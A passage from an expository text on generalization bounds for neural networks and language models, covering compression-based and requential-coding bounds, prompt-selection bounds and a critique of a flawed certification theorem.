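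Finzi and colleagues replaced it with an inequality that uses the variation in the losses, as Bernstein's does. They measured this variation around the average loss under the model's own predicted probabilities, because the true expected loss depends on the true probabilities of the next token, which nobody knows. The average under the model's predictions can be computed before the next token appears, as the proof requires.

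Let D be the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, b the number of bits per parameter and V the size of the vocabulary. The complexity per token is C = (N/D) × b × ln 2, plus a negligible term for δ. With high probability, the risk exceeds the training loss by at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + q.

Σ measures how far the losses are from their expected values under the model's predictions. The term √(2C) comes from smoothing the predictions, and q is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights to b bits. The main term is proportional to C, whereas Azuma's inequality gives one proportional to √C. For C = 1/9 and a vocabulary of 50,000, this reduces the main term from about 2.5 to 1.2.

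Their worked example uses 3-bit weights and 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. C is then about 1/9, and the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, so the bound is about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural.) Their measurements suggest a larger Σ than the example assumes, since the fitted curve never falls below 0.27, but this adds less than 0.1 to the bound.

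A typical training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a risk of at most 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The bound is well below the roughly 11 nats of guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, but it is far too loose for comparing two good models.

Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and excluded the largest model because the rounding failed on it. The bound improved with size because larger models had lower training losses, less variation and smaller rounding errors. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), did not improve, because the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

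The guarantee is narrower than one on ordinary risk because it covers only the expected loss on a newly drawn next token after each passage already in the training data. A low expected loss of this kind does not strictly imply that the model will do well on new documents or write good text.

### Describing the training instead of the weights

When a file uses a fixed number of bits per parameter, its size doesn't depend on how much the network has learned. Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimated how much information the Pythia models had learned, using the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, which suggested that C falls as models grow. But it proves nothing about generalization, because it doesn't come with a way to rebuild the model from that many bits.

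Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a code that does. It describes a "student" model by describing how to train it. A "teacher" model learns from real text, but the code doesn't have to include the teacher. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches of training text from its own predictions, using a known random seed. The teacher accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's own distribution. The student trains on this batch, and the code records only the batch's number in the list of candidates. Anyone with the starting network, the seed and these numbers can repeat the training and get exactly the same student.

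The number of bits needed for a step depends on how much the teacher's and student's distributions differ. If a batch is eight times as probable under the teacher as under the student, the student has to generate roughly eight batches before a suitable one appears, and recording the number of that batch takes about three bits. If the distributions are identical, the first batch is suitable. On average, a step takes slightly more bits than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. The total number of bits does not depend directly on the number of parameters or on how unpredictable the text is.

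For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and Σ = 0.3, the formula of Finzi and colleagues gives a risk at most 0.7 nats above the training loss, compared with 2.1 nats at 4 bits per parameter. For models trained at this ratio, Qiu and colleagues found that their bound was tighter than one computed from an idealized 4-bit file that loses no accuracy.

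Their bound also becomes tighter as models grow, because the number of bits per parameter falls. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, despite having up to 100 times as many parameters. If the trend continues, the guaranteed gap will eventually shrink to zero. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass.

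So far this method is practical for measuring a model's complexity, but not for storing the model. Calculating the code length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Producing the code itself could take impossibly long, because the number of proposals grows exponentially with the disagreement at each step, but the guarantee requires only that the code exists. The code length never falls during training, even if the student later forgets what it learned early on, so the model's true complexity may be lower than the code length.

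### Choosing a prompt

Engineers often adapt a finished language model to a task by changing only its prompt, the written instructions it receives. A prompt takes far fewer bits to describe than a network. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues weighted every possible prompt by the probability that a language model would produce it. The weighted union bound is then tighter for natural phrases than for strange ones. For image classification with plenty of data, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the true error.

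In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried this with only 150 to 300 examples, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognize hate speech in online comments. They first gave the weighting model a short description of the task, which made relevant prompts more probable. An automated search for the prompt with the lowest bound then returned "Is this hate speech?", whose probability has a natural logarithm of −17.4. If every sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 had the same weight, the logarithm would be about −54.

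The prompt's error rate was 13.1% on the examples used in the search and 11.2% on test data. The upper bound on its error rate, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%. Without the task description, the best bound was 88.2%. A search for accuracy alone produced a long prompt with a log probability of −83.3 and a bound above 100%. The basic weighted bound with δ = 0.05 requires 1,021 examples for the short prompt and 4,313 for the long one to keep the gap below 0.1.

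The short prompt also had a slightly lower test error than the long one (14.1%), but the confidence intervals overlap. Madras and colleagues obtained the lowest test error, 10.4%, with a task description fitted to successful prompts from an earlier search. The weights must not depend on the examples used to evaluate the bound, so the bound for that prompt (69.5%) would be invalid if the two searches shared examples.

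### Certifying the model in use

Many of these bounds apply to a different model from the one people use. Finzi and colleagues prove a bound for a smoothed network with rounded weights, and Qiu and colleagues prove one for a student trained to imitate the original. The difference matters little when the two models make nearly the same predictions on new data, but the bound does not guarantee that they do.

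Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, tried to bound the error of the original networks. They divided the space of possible images into 200 regions. Their bound adds two terms to the training error, one for how unevenly the training images are spread over the regions and one for how many regions contain any. They evaluated it on 30 published ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. For ResNet50, the training error was 13.1%, the test error 23.9% and the bound 49.8%. Basing the regions on separate validation images lowered the bound to 39.6%.

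However, the theorem is false. With the first set of regions, the bound is the training error plus 36.65 percentage points for every network. Vapnik's program, which stores the sample and gives one fixed answer to everything else, has a training error of zero, so the bound would guarantee an error rate of at most 36.65%. But the program's error rate on new ImageNet images would be about 99.9%, because ImageNet has 1,000 kinds of object.

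The mistaken step treats the training images as fresh random draws even after the network has learned from them. Khurgin made the same mistake in 1965. The bound exceeded the test error for all 30 networks, but adding 37 points to the training error of almost any good network would also give a number above its test error.

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) evaluate a trained language model on new data. They add a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Limiting the dictionary to P of its m features gives a finite class, with one member for each possible choice of P features. They apply the union bound to this class and add the measured difference in loss between the original model and the version with the autoencoder. For GPT-2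 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound became better than random guessing with about 50,000 evaluation samples.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model would give a tighter bound. The model was finished before they drew the evaluation data, so there is only one candidate and no union bound is needed. For a loss with a range of 15, 50,000 independent samples are enough to estimate its risk to within about 0.09. They prefer the longer argument because they want to explain why the model generalizes.
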